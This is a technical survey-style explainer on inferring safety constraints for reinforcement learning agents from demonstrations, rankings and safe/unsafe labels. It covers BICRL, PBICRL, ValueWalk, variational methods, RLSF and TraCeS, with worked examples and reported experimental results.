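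The proof relies on a 1993 theorem by Applegate and Kannan about functions that are nearly log-concave, which roughly means that they have a single peak. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the posterior, with each reward between $-d$ and $d$. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of reward, and that between any two reward vectors it falls at most $\beta$ below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The chain then mixes in

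$$O\!\left(N^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2\beta} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps. For $n$ observed actions, the argument gives $\beta = 2\alpha n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the proof implicitly takes $n$ to be no larger than $N$. Capping rewards at order $1/N$ keeps $\beta$ constant. Without the cap, 25 observed actions with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1 give a $\beta$ of 500, and the bound contains a factor of $e^{1000}$. The sampler may still mix quickly, but the theorem no longer says so.

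The cap on rewards changes which posterior the chain samples, although Ramachandran and Amir argue that it is not really a restriction because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Capping rewards at $1/N$ and then multiplying them by $N$ is equivalent to capping them at 1 and assuming an expert whose $\alpha$ is $N$ times smaller. With $N = 81$ states, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-values of two actions can differ by at most 0.25, so the modelled expert is at most 1.28 times as likely to take the best action as the worst. Each observed action therefore carries little information. Constraint inference usually starts with demonstrations from careful experts, but the guarantee applies to near-random ones.

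### Replacing rewards with indicators

BICRL, the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, keeps the propose-and-accept loop but samples constraints instead of rewards. Each candidate consists of one indicator per state, 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed, plus a penalty weight $w$. A proposal changes either one indicator or $w$. The sampler then solves the MDP with the penalised reward $R_w$, computes the likelihood of the demonstrations and accepts or rejects the change.

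In the three-route example, suppose the constraint is hard, so $w$ plays no role, and the expert took the long route once. A chain that starts with nothing forbidden might first propose to forbid x. This raises the likelihood from 0.090 to 0.269, so the chain accepts. Forbidding y as well raises the likelihood to 1, so the chain accepts that too. It then accepts a proposal to reopen y with probability 0.269 and a proposal to reopen x with probability 0.119. If it proposes each half the time, it leaves the set {x, y} about once every five steps. Over a long run, it spends 67.7% of its time at {x, y}, which matches that set's posterior probability.

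A flip costs more to evaluate than a PolicyWalk step. If the old policy remains optimal after the chain forbids a cell $c$, linearity gives the new values directly:

$$V_{\text{new}}^\pi(s) = V_{\text{old}}^\pi(s) - w\, d^\pi(s,c)$$

where $d^\pi(s,c)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $c$ from $s$. However, a flip changes the reward by the whole penalty at once. With a penalty of 10 and a grid spacing of 0.1, it is equivalent to a hundred PolicyWalk steps in the same direction, so the old policy is more often a poor starting point for the new one.

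The choice of likelihood also affects the cost. According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL uses the maximum causal entropy model, the version of the maximum entropy model for stochastic environments. With a finite penalty and no discounting, it can be written as

$$Q(s,a) = R_w(s) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \quad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \quad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The Boltzmann likelihood assumes that the expert may make a mistake now but will act perfectly afterwards, while these "soft" values also allow for later mistakes. The soft policy depends on every reward the expert might encounter, so it changes with almost every proposal. PolicyWalk's check for whether the old policy is still optimal therefore saves no computation, and the sampler has to solve for the values again.

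Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies the penalty weight $w$ by the logarithm of an indicator that is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any positive weight rules out forbidden actions completely and the data cannot affect the weight. An implementation that learns $w$ needs a finite penalty, as in the equations above.

They also describe using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is valid if each run uses new demonstrations, but reusing old ones counts the same evidence again. In the three-route example, the probability that both cells are forbidden would rise from 0.677 to 0.914 after a second pass over the single demonstration.

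### Incomplete, imperfect and noisy demonstrations

BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from individual state-action pairs, because its likelihood has one factor per observed action. If a sensor misses part of a journey, the sampler leaves out the factors for the missing actions. The result is less certain but not biased, as long as the gaps are unrelated to what the expert was doing. A model that scores whole trajectories would have to sum over every way of filling the gap.

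BICRL can also learn from experts who sometimes break the rules. Scobee and Sastry note that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration satisfies it. If the expert takes the short route on one trip in ten and the long route on the rest, the best hard constraint that allows these trips forbids only y, and gives the ten trips a likelihood of 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. The best-fitting penalty, 4.5 on both cells, gives them a likelihood of 0.028, several million times higher. BICRL tolerates mistakes because its penalty is finite, so it also has the weaknesses of penalties, including a tendency to treat deliberate risks as mistakes.

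When outcomes are random, it is not obvious what forbidding a state means. If moves go astray 5% of the time, a strict rule would remove every action that could end in a forbidden cell, which could close most of a narrow corridor. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 approach that permits an action if its chance of reaching each forbidden state is below a threshold. A penalty needs no threshold, because the Q-value already averages over outcomes. With a penalty of 10, a 5% chance of entering a forbidden cell lowers an action's value by 0.5.

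Priors carry over as well, and the Ising prior suits constraints better than rewards. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, where it makes the rewards of neighbouring states correlated. Physicists developed the Ising model for magnets whose elements point either up or down, so it fits a map of 0s and 1s. It can also express the fact that real obstacles tend to cover adjacent cells. However, it makes single flips less likely to be accepted, because changing one cell in the middle of an obstacle makes that cell differ from all its neighbours.

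### Forbidden cells that matter jointly

A 9-by-9 grid with 8 reward features has 8 unknown weights, or 81 unknown rewards if every cell has its own. It has 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, possible constraint sets. This number does not by itself rule out MCMC, which does not need to visit every set. If the expert had no reason to visit a cell, the likelihood barely depends on whether that cell is constrained, so with a uniform prior the chain accepts nearly every proposal to add or remove that constraint. If the chain picks cells at random, it needs about 400 proposals on average to try all 81 at least once.

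The harder cases involve cells whose effects depend on each other. Suppose an expert takes a safe route although several shortcuts, each through a different cell, would earn 5 more reward. At a temperature of 1, the likelihood of one safe demonstration depends on how many shortcuts are open.

| Open shortcuts | Likelihood of a safe demonstration | Effect of closing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0013 | × 1.25 |
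| 4 | 0.0017 | × 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | × 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | × 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | × 149 |
| 0 | 1 | |

When there are two shortcuts, closing the first only doubles the likelihood, because the expert would still be expected to take the other. Closing the second then multiplies the likelihood by about 149, so the evidence supports the two constraints together much more strongly than either alone.

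This pattern is awkward for methods that add one constraint at a time and stop when the gains become small. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) tested such a method on a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations. The first three constraints greatly raised the likelihood, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was correct, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. Stopping early works well when gains shrink like this. But with two equal shortcuts, the second constraint brings the larger gain, and a rule that required each constraint to at least triple the likelihood would stop before finding it.

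A sampler has no such stopping rule and would soon forbid both shortcuts. After five safe demonstrations, it would accept a proposal to reopen either one only about once in 7 × 10¹⁰ attempts, so it would almost never leave that constraint set. Staying there is correct in this example, because under a uniform prior the posterior probability that at least one shortcut is open is only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Getting stuck would be a problem only if another constraint set also explained the demonstrations well.

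With hard constraints, deterministic moves and a uniform prior, the chain can always reach such an explanation without passing through a worse one. To move between any two constraint sets that permit the demonstrations, it can first add the cells of the second set to the first one by one, which never lowers the likelihood. It can then remove the cells that belong only to the first set, and the likelihood never falls below that of the second. The chain may still take a long time to find this path by random flips.

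A more realistic prior can create a valley of low probability between two equally likely constraint sets. For example, a passage five cells wide might be blocked by a wall in either of two places, with an open row between them. Either wall would explain why the expert went around, and each cell has a 10% prior chance of being forbidden. The chain flips one cell at a time, so it can get from one wall to the other by building the second before removing the first. But each extra forbidden cell divides the prior probability by 9, which makes the set containing both walls 9⁵, or 59,049, times less probable than either wall alone. The chain could instead open a gap in the first wall, but after five demonstrations, this divides the likelihood by at least 7 × 10¹⁰. A short run would probably find only one wall, and the resulting estimate would make that wall look nearly certain even though the other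 is just as likely.

Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this failure, because the chains will settle on different walls. Proposals that move a whole row of forbidden cells at once can fix it if the reverse move is equally likely. Designing such proposals requires some idea of what the constraints look like.

Cells can also act as substitutes. If a single shortcut, again worth 5 more than the safe route, passes through cells p and q, forbidding either cell closes it. With a uniform prior and one demonstration of the safe route, each cell has a probability of 0.665 of being forbidden, and the shortcut has a probability of 0.998 of being closed. Treating the two cells as independent would lower the shortcut's probability of being closed to 0.888, and forbidding only cells whose probability exceeds 0.7 would leave it open.

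This affects how to summarise BICRL's samples. Liu and colleagues describe two estimates, the most probable candidate and the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean for rewards, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. For constraints, the mean of the indicators only gives a separate probability for each cell, so it loses the information that p or q must be forbidden, which the sampled sets preserve.

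### Dividing the grid into regions

Papadimitriou and colleagues also proposed Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and combines the results into a global estimate. They report that it is accurate and computationally efficient. Splitting the environment could save a lot of computation, because dividing a 9-by-9 grid into nine 3-by-3 blocks leaves 512 possible constraint sets in each block, few enough to list completely.

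This loses more accuracy when cells in different regions interact strongly. Suppose the two shortcuts lie in different regions, and the inference for each region assumes that everything outside it is open. One demonstration then gives each shortcut a 0.666 probability of being forbidden, compared with 0.990 when a single calculation covers both. Regions work best when the alternatives that an expert passed up lie in the same region.

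### Sampling values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk spends most of its effort going from rewards to Q-values. The opposite direction is much easier. If the optimal Q-values are known, the Bellman equation gives the reward in one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler that moves through Q-values and computes the rewards from them. Each step takes little computation, and the sampler can compute gradients of the posterior, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradients to make long moves that the chain is still likely to accept. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and was the first MCMC method for Bayesian IRL in continuous spaces.

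The method relies on every set of Q-values corresponding to some acceptable reward. This is true when the reward is completely unknown, but not when the nominal reward is known and only the constraint is missing. In that case, the difference between the nominal reward and the reward computed from the Q-values must be exactly zero in allowed states and exactly $w$ in forbidden ones.

In the three-route example, each Q-value is the total reward of a route. The nominal values are 10, 9 and 8 for the short, middle and long routes, and a constraint can only subtract $w$ from the first two. A continuous sampler might draw 6.2, 7.9 and 8.3, which imply penalties of 3.8 on the short route and 1.1 on the middle route, and a bonus of 0.3 on the long route. No constraint set can produce this combination.

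A 9-by-9 grid with four moves per cell has 324 Q-values. For each constraint set, the valid combinations of Q-values form a single curve as $w$ varies. Together these curves have zero volume in the 324-dimensional space, so a continuous sampler has zero probability of drawing a valid combination. Rounding each penalty to 0 or $w$ leaves Q-values that don't match the rounded rewards. Correcting them requires solving the MDP, which ValueWalk was designed to avoid.

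Another option is to replace the two exact values with narrow peaks. If the penalty is 10 and each peak is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density halfway between them is about $e^{1250}$ times lower than at the peaks, so the chain cannot cross and no cell ever changes from allowed to forbidden. A standard deviation of 2 makes crossing easy, but it also allows penalties and bonuses of 2 or more in cells that are supposed to be unrestricted. These are larger than the differences between the three routes, so the result is closer to ordinary reward inference than to constraint inference. Gradients can still help to sample the penalty weight, which is one of the 82 unknowns.

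### Variational methods

The variational method of Bajgar and colleagues also works with Q-values. A neural network takes a state-action pair and produces a mean and standard deviation for its Q-value, plus a set of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with those of other pairs. The correlations matter because the likelihood depends only on differences between Q-values and because the Bellman equation links values along a path. The method approximates the maximum over actions with a Gaussian, so the reward distribution is also Gaussian and training needs neither MCMC nor repeated planning.

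They tested the method on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. The method's 90% intervals contained a state's true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, a 2021 variational method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar.

The approximation was weaker in the tails. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst 10% of the posterior, the ValueWalk policy scored 62.1 on that measure and the variational policy scored 49.7. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal under the true reward. On the Atari game Pong, the method scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 of a leading imitation method that provides no posterior over rewards.

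This removes much of the difficulty with scale for rewards, but a Gaussian has the wrong shape for constraints. Suppose a cell is equally likely to have a penalty of 10 or no penalty. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 45% of its probability on penalties between 2 and 8, which are impossible. It puts another 16% on negative penalties, which would reward the agent for entering the cell.

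Liu and colleagues describe Variational ICRL, a 2023 method that uses a more suitable family of distributions. It gives each state-action pair a Beta distribution over how permissible the pair is, from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution can have peaks at both ends, so it can represent a cell that is probably either forbidden or allowed. The method also works in continuous spaces, where BICRL's list of indicators is not available. However, it draws each pair's permissibility separately, so it cannot represent the constraint that at least one of p and q must be forbidden.

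Changing the type of data is another way to avoid repeated planning. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, includes BICRL and a later Bayesian method that learns from ranked groups of demonstrations. The later method does not compute a new policy at each iteration, which removes the step in the chain that takes the most computation.

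## Inferring constraints from ranked demonstrations

BICRL needs planning, which slows it down, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on everything else the expert could have done. With rankings, a sampler can compute the likelihood without solving the MDP, because the probability that a person judges one recorded run to be better than another depends only on those two runs.

### The Bradley-Terry model

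The usual likelihood for a ranking comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$ is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}}$$

This is a Boltzmann choice between two options, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. When $\beta = 1$, each of two runs with equal rewards has a 50% probability of being ranked higher, and a run whose reward is greater by 3 has a 95% probability.

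In the three-route example, suppose someone ranks the long route above the short one. If x is open, the short route is worth 2 more, and this ranking has a probability of 0.119. If x is forbidden, the ranking is certain. The probability that x is forbidden therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.893. Ranking the long route above the middle one raises the probability that y is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.788. A single demonstration of the long route gave 0.858 and 0.757, so the two comparisons are about as informative as one choice among three routes.

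Rankings can also provide evidence about places that a good expert never visits. The route through cell z has a reward of only 2. Ranking it below the long route provides almost no evidence about z, because the low reward already explains the ranking. But if someone ranks it below a route that avoids z and has a reward of only 1, the probability that z is forbidden rises from 0.5 to 0.788, even though no competent demonstrator would take either route.

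### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, built a posterior sampler on this likelihood, called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX. They first train a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action led from one screen to the next, predicting the next state, estimating how far apart in time two screens are, and reproducing the rankings. They then freeze the network and treat its 64 outputs as features $\phi(s)$, with an unknown weight vector $w$. The total reward of a run is

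$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau$$

where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features along the run. The sums never change, so the sampler computes them once. Each proposed $w$ then costs one dot product per run. With 12 demonstrations, 768 multiplications provide all the rewards needed to score the 66 possible pairs.

Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimated that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample, because it would have to train a new game-playing agent for each proposed reward.

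The experiments used five Atari games and 12 ranked demonstrations of mediocre play, with the score hidden from the learner. The table compares agents trained on the posterior mean reward, agents trained on the single most probable reward, and T-REX, a 2019 method that fits one reward to the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
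| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration on every game, whether it used the posterior mean reward or the most probable reward. The mean was usually the safer choice, and on Enduro using it gave a score more than three times as high.

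Rankings are not always the better source of data. Standard Bayesian IRL performed significantly better than Bayesian REX on small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. In that test, Bayesian REX had to create rankings by placing random behaviour below the demonstrations. Bayesian REX performed better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

The speed also depends on freezing the features. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights of the 64 features but not about the features themselves. If the pre-trained features don't capture a rare hazard, none of the sampled rewards will account for it, and the omission won't show up as uncertainty in the posterior.

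Brown and colleagues used the samples to bound a policy's return. Bajgar and colleagues later applied a variational method to Atari games without needing rankings, while Daniel Brown and Dimitris Papadimitriou, who co-wrote BICRL, applied the ranking likelihood to constraints.

### PBICRL

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, introduced Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning, or PBICRL. It splits the reward into a known part and an unknown penalty:

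$$r(s) = (w_n + c \circ w_p)^\top \phi(s)$$

The vector $w_n$ holds the nominal weights, $w_p$ the penalty weights, and $c$ a list of switches, each 0 or 1. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a feature's penalty applies only if its switch is 1. A feature might indicate that a robot is inside a particular region. Without switches, a continuous sampler would almost never set a penalty to exactly zero, and every feature would look at least slightly constrained.

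A person sorts the runs into groups from best to worst, because comparing every pair by hand would be tedious. PBICRL treats each run as preferable to every run in a worse group. Sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 produces 10,800 comparisons.

The likelihood differs from the standard Bradley-Terry model in two ways. It uses the average reward per step, $\bar r(\tau)$, because runs can have different lengths, and it subtracts a margin $m$ from the preferred run:

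$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m} + e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_j)}}$$

Each pair of groups has its own margin, so the margins can specify that hitting a pedestrian is far worse than brushing a branch, while brushing a branch is only slightly worse than a clean run. The standard model cannot represent these differences in severity. A large margin makes the ranking improbable unless the gap in average reward is also large, which increases the difference between the inferred penalties.

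The sampler works as follows:

1. Start with random switches and penalty weights.
2. Pick a feature at random. Either flip its switch or add Gaussian noise to its penalty weight. In the two experiments with known features, three proposals in four flip a switch.
3. Compute the likelihood of all the comparisons, and accept or reject the proposal by PolicyWalk's rule, with the likelihood in place of the posterior.
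4. After a fixed number of iterations, return the most probable switches and weights.

The same loop would work on a 9-by-9 grid with one switch per cell. If the sampler stores how often each run visits each cell, flipping a cell's switch changes a run's total by the penalty times the number of times the run visits that cell. However, the rankings provide no evidence about cells that none of the recorded runs visit.

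### Results on four simulated tasks

In the first test, a point mass moves across a plane towards a goal and should avoid an orange region, with a true penalty of 10, and a red one, with a true penalty of 100. Papadimitriou and Brown provided three groups of 60 runs: clean runs, runs through orange and runs through red. A version of Bayesian preference learning without switches assigned penalties to features that should have had none, while PBICRL identified the two constraints correctly. With all margins set to zero, PBICRL still underestimated the red penalty, but adding margins brought the estimates much closer to the true values.

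The second test used Fetch-Reach, a simulated robot arm, with penalties of 20 and 100. Margins again improved the estimates. On their project page, Papadimitriou and Brown also show that arms trained on PBICRL's weights violated the constraints less than arms trained on the baseline's.

The other two tests used running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, and PBICRL was given neither the location of the constraint nor its penalty. The penalty was 50 for each step HalfCheetah spent beyond position 8, and 100 for each step Ant spent beyond position 10. PBICRL estimated the boundary from 100 good and 100 bad runs. Its mean squared error was 0.073 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant, compared with 69.74 and 103.37 for the method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. The square roots of that method's errors are 8.4 and 10.2, so it placed both boundaries near the robots'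 starting positions.

The comparison favours PBICRL because it received 100 runs labelled as bad, while the other method received 200 runs presented as good, including some unmarked runs that violated the constraint. The result therefore shows the value of labelled violations at least as much as that of the algorithm.

PBICRL took about 3,300 seconds on HalfCheetah and 3,200 on Ant, while the competing method took about 20,650 and 22,700. Papadimitriou and Brown call this an order-of-magnitude difference, but the ratios are 6.3 and 7.2.

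Accuracy depended heavily on the number of runs:

| Runs per group | HalfCheetah error | Ant error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.68 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

The HalfCheetah error with 20 runs is an average over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 98.68. These numbers could come from four reasonable estimates and one that placed the boundary about 16 units away. A user who ran only that seed would get a single estimate, with nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

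### One violation in a long run

PBICRL is fast because it treats constraints as additive penalties, so it has all the problems that penalties have in new tasks. Its likelihood cannot handle a hard constraint, because if both demonstrations in a comparison violate the constraint, both have a reward of minus infinity and the likelihood is undefined.

Averaging also weakens the effect of a single violation in a long run. Suppose two 500-step runs earn the same nominal reward, but one of them breaks the rule once, for a penalty of 50. Their average rewards per step differ by only 0.1, so at a temperature of 1 the model gives a probability of 52.5% that a person prefers the safe run. The penalty would have to be about 1,470 for this probability to reach 95%. If both runs were 10 steps long, a penalty of 50 would give a probability of 99.3%.

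The HalfCheetah and Ant experiments do not test brief violations in long runs. Those robots incur the penalty at every step beyond the boundary, so a run that crosses it early has a large average penalty. A brief collision in a long drive would have much less influence on the estimate. Using total reward instead of the average would solve this problem, but long runs would then tend to have larger rewards and penalties just because they are long.

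### Penalty size, margins and confidence

Like demonstrations, consistent rankings set no upper limit on the penalty. Suppose the 100 bad HalfCheetah runs each spend half their time beyond the boundary and otherwise earn the same as the good ones. At a temperature of 1 and without margins, a penalty of 20 is 0.64 times as likely as the true penalty of 50, while a penalty of 500 is just as likely as 50. The sampler has no prior to rule out the larger value. It can still find the boundary accurately, because the boundary's location determines which runs look bad. But if it also returns a penalty close to 50, something other than the likelihood must explain it, such as the starting point or chain length.

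With a known nominal reward, PBICRL cannot fix the length of the weight vector as Bayesian REX does, and margins do not limit the penalty either. A margin of 2.9 means that the average rewards must differ by 2.9 more to produce the same probability, but beyond that point the likelihood is as flat as it would be without a margin. Margins add information about the relative severity of violations, which the expert must supply. In the point-mass test, the expert states that the gap between the orange and red groups is about four times the gap between the clean and orange groups. Papadimitriou and Brown then try several sets of margins, infer the constraints for each, and keep the set whose inferred rewards best match this ratio. They took the ratio from the true rewards, so the test represents an expert who judges severity accurately.

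Margins also make the likelihood harder to interpret as a probability. If two runs have equal average rewards and the margin is 2.9, the formula gives each run a probability of 0.052 of being preferred. The remaining 0.896 is not assigned to any outcome the model describes. This does not matter much when searching for a good estimate, but it does matter when reading a 95% bound off the posterior.

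Grouped rankings create a larger problem for bounds because they count each label many times. In the example with a single violation in 500 steps, each comparison favours a penalty of 50 over no penalty by a factor of 1.05. If the 100 good and 100 bad runs formed 100 separate pairs, the combined factor would be 131. PBICRL compares every good run with every bad one, and the 10,000 comparisons give a factor of about 10²¹², even though the person sorted only 200 runs in both cases. Treating the comparisons as independent makes the posterior far too narrow.

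Papadimitriou and Brown report only the most probable estimate, and mention safe policies and active learning as possible uses of the posterior. Those uses would require a proper prior on the penalty and a likelihood that does not count the same label a hundred times.

### Labels for safe and unsafe runs

A person can also judge a run directly as safe or unsafe. This suits hard constraints better than averaging does, because one violation is enough to make a run unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide each run into segments and ask an evaluator to mark a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is safe, the probability of a safe label is a product:

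$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t)$$

One value near zero makes the product small, however long the segment, but so do many values slightly below 1. If a network gives every step a 99% chance of being safe, it gives a 500-step segment only a 0.7% chance. Chirra and colleagues found this product hard to train on, so they replaced it with a simpler rule that gives every state in a segment the segment's label. Their method, RLSF, classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

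If the labels are correct and cover every state, this rule never misses an unsafe state, because such a state appears only in unsafe segments. It can misclassify a safe state as unsafe if that state usually comes just before a dangerous one, such as the approach to a cliff. These errors make the agent too cautious. Shorter segments reduce them but require more labelling.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) returns to the product and trains a network to output its factors, one between 0 and 1 for each step of a run. The product of the factors so far is the probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. Each factor can depend on earlier steps, so the network can also represent a limit on cumulative cost. TraCeS learns this limit from the labels, whereas RLSF must be given it in advance.

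Low and colleagues' main comparison covers eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 that TraCeS never observed. TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit on all eight, while RLSF exceeded the limit on one and a simpler method, which also had to learn the limit, exceeded it on five. TraCeS used fewer labels than RLSF on six of the eight tasks, although RLSF often earned more reward on the walking robots. In a small test with human labels, 100 labelled runs per seed were enough for TraCeS to produce a higher share of safe runs than either alternative.

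TraCeS requires a policy that produces acceptable runs at least 90% of the time, which is close to a limit on violation probability. To make the problem solvable, Low and colleagues replace this requirement with a stricter one, under which the negative logarithms of the factors must sum to at most 0.105 on average. They cap each step's contribution at 7. If a run contains a one-step violation that the network is certain about, the run contributes 7, so at most 1.5% of runs can contain such a violation. The 90% target can therefore act more like a 98.5% target.

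Labels on partial runs may also help to distinguish a failure set from the backward reachable tube around it, which a safe expert's demonstrations cannot do. Suppose a recording stops after a crash has become unavoidable but before it happens. If the evaluator marks the recording as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, the label can distinguish the two sets. An evaluator who foresees the crash might mark it as unsafe, so the instructions to evaluators would determine which constraint the method learns.

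RLSF and TraCeS each train a network and provide no posterior over constraints. TraCeS computes a spread for each run to decide which runs to label, but Low and colleagues say this spread does not measure model uncertainty as an ensemble would.

On a grid, a posterior over constraint sets is easy to define from labels. Suppose the evaluator gives the wrong label 5% of the time and marks a run through cells p and q as unsafe. The likelihood is 0.95 for any constraint set that contains p or q and 0.05 for one that contains neither. With a uniform prior, the probability that at least one of the two cells is forbidden rises from 0.75 to 0.983, but the probability that any given one is forbidden is only 0.655. A sampler only has to check whether each recorded run touches the proposed set. It needs no planning and no penalty weight, so it avoids PBICRL's problem with unlimited penalties.

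### Rankings and average costs

Soft constraints also depend on how bad each violation is. Suppose four runs have costs of 0, 10, 20 and 30, for an average of 15. If the last cost were 300 instead, the average would be 82.5, but the ranking would be the same. An average cost limit of 20 would allow the first set of runs but not the second.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that in practice a few runs often accumulate very high costs, because one accident leads to others. They found that the standard Bradley-Terry model tends to infer a symmetric distribution of costs and so underestimates the average. Their model also uses safety labels, treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose estimated cost is set to zero.

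Their remedy, a "dead zone", is to train the model to give unsafe runs a cost above some positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. Mathematically, this is PBICRL's margin applied only to unsafe runs. The table shows the true average cost on three navigation tasks, with the return in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Known cost function | Dead zone | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
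| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The plain model exceeded every limit, while RLSF was so cautious that it earned little reward. The dead zone kept the cost just below the limit on all three tasks.

The size of the dead zone still needs tuning. A value of 1 worked best before policy training, and a value of 2 made the agent too cautious. During training, Li and colleagues adjust the size until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in new labels. This corrects errors about which runs are unsafe, but the labels contain no direct information about whether an unsafe run has a cost of 30 or 300. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes in their feedback.

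### When people have different goals

PBICRL assumes that everyone who ranks the runs shares one known nominal reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, people want different things, such as different speeds, but all want to avoid the same unsafe states.

They prove that a single reward learned from unlimited rankings will rank every safe run above every unsafe one if the shared penalty is large enough. For runs of 500 steps in which personal rewards never exceed 1 per step, the penalty must exceed 1,000. However, the learned reward also reflects the goals of whoever contributed the most data, and adding it to a new task's reward requires choosing a weight for each. Lin and Brown found that results were very sensitive to this choice. The agent violated constraints when the learned reward had too little weight, and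 pursued the majority's goal instead of the new one when it had too much.

They avoid the choice by learning a collection of safe skills from the rankings, then training a second policy on only the new task's reward to combine those skills. In six simulated environments with balanced data, the two versions of this method had 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent that ignored safety. An agent trained on an equal mix of the two rewards had 5% and earned less reward. When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based method's average scores changed by less than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the reward of a method that knows the true constraint, while the scores for mixed rewards worsened by at least 0.1.

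This improves safety in new tasks without requiring a specified penalty weight, but it does not produce an explicit constraint. The agent stays safe by choosing among learned behaviours, so there is no map of forbidden states to inspect and no posterior over such maps. Randomly flipped rankings also made the learned behaviour less safe.

### Replacing bad runs with simulated ones

PBICRL, RLSF and TraCeS all need recorded constraint violations. These are easy to collect in simulation, but collecting them on a real car or robot means violating the constraint on purpose. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method avoids this by simulating the runs that violate the constraint.

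The method adds random noise to the actions in short stretches of an expert's run. It keeps the altered stretches whose predicted reward, including an estimate of what the agent could get afterwards, is higher than the expert's. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every stretch it keeps must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

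In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also had access to possibly unsafe runs, averaged 0.425. On five robot tasks, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE but earned less reward on three.

A simulated stretch that beats the expert's implies that at least one of its steps is forbidden, as an unsafe label does in RLSF. Zhang and colleagues train their network to raise the average constraint value over the whole stretch, so the network may also mark safe steps as forbidden. They report that most steps in the selected stretches were unsafe.

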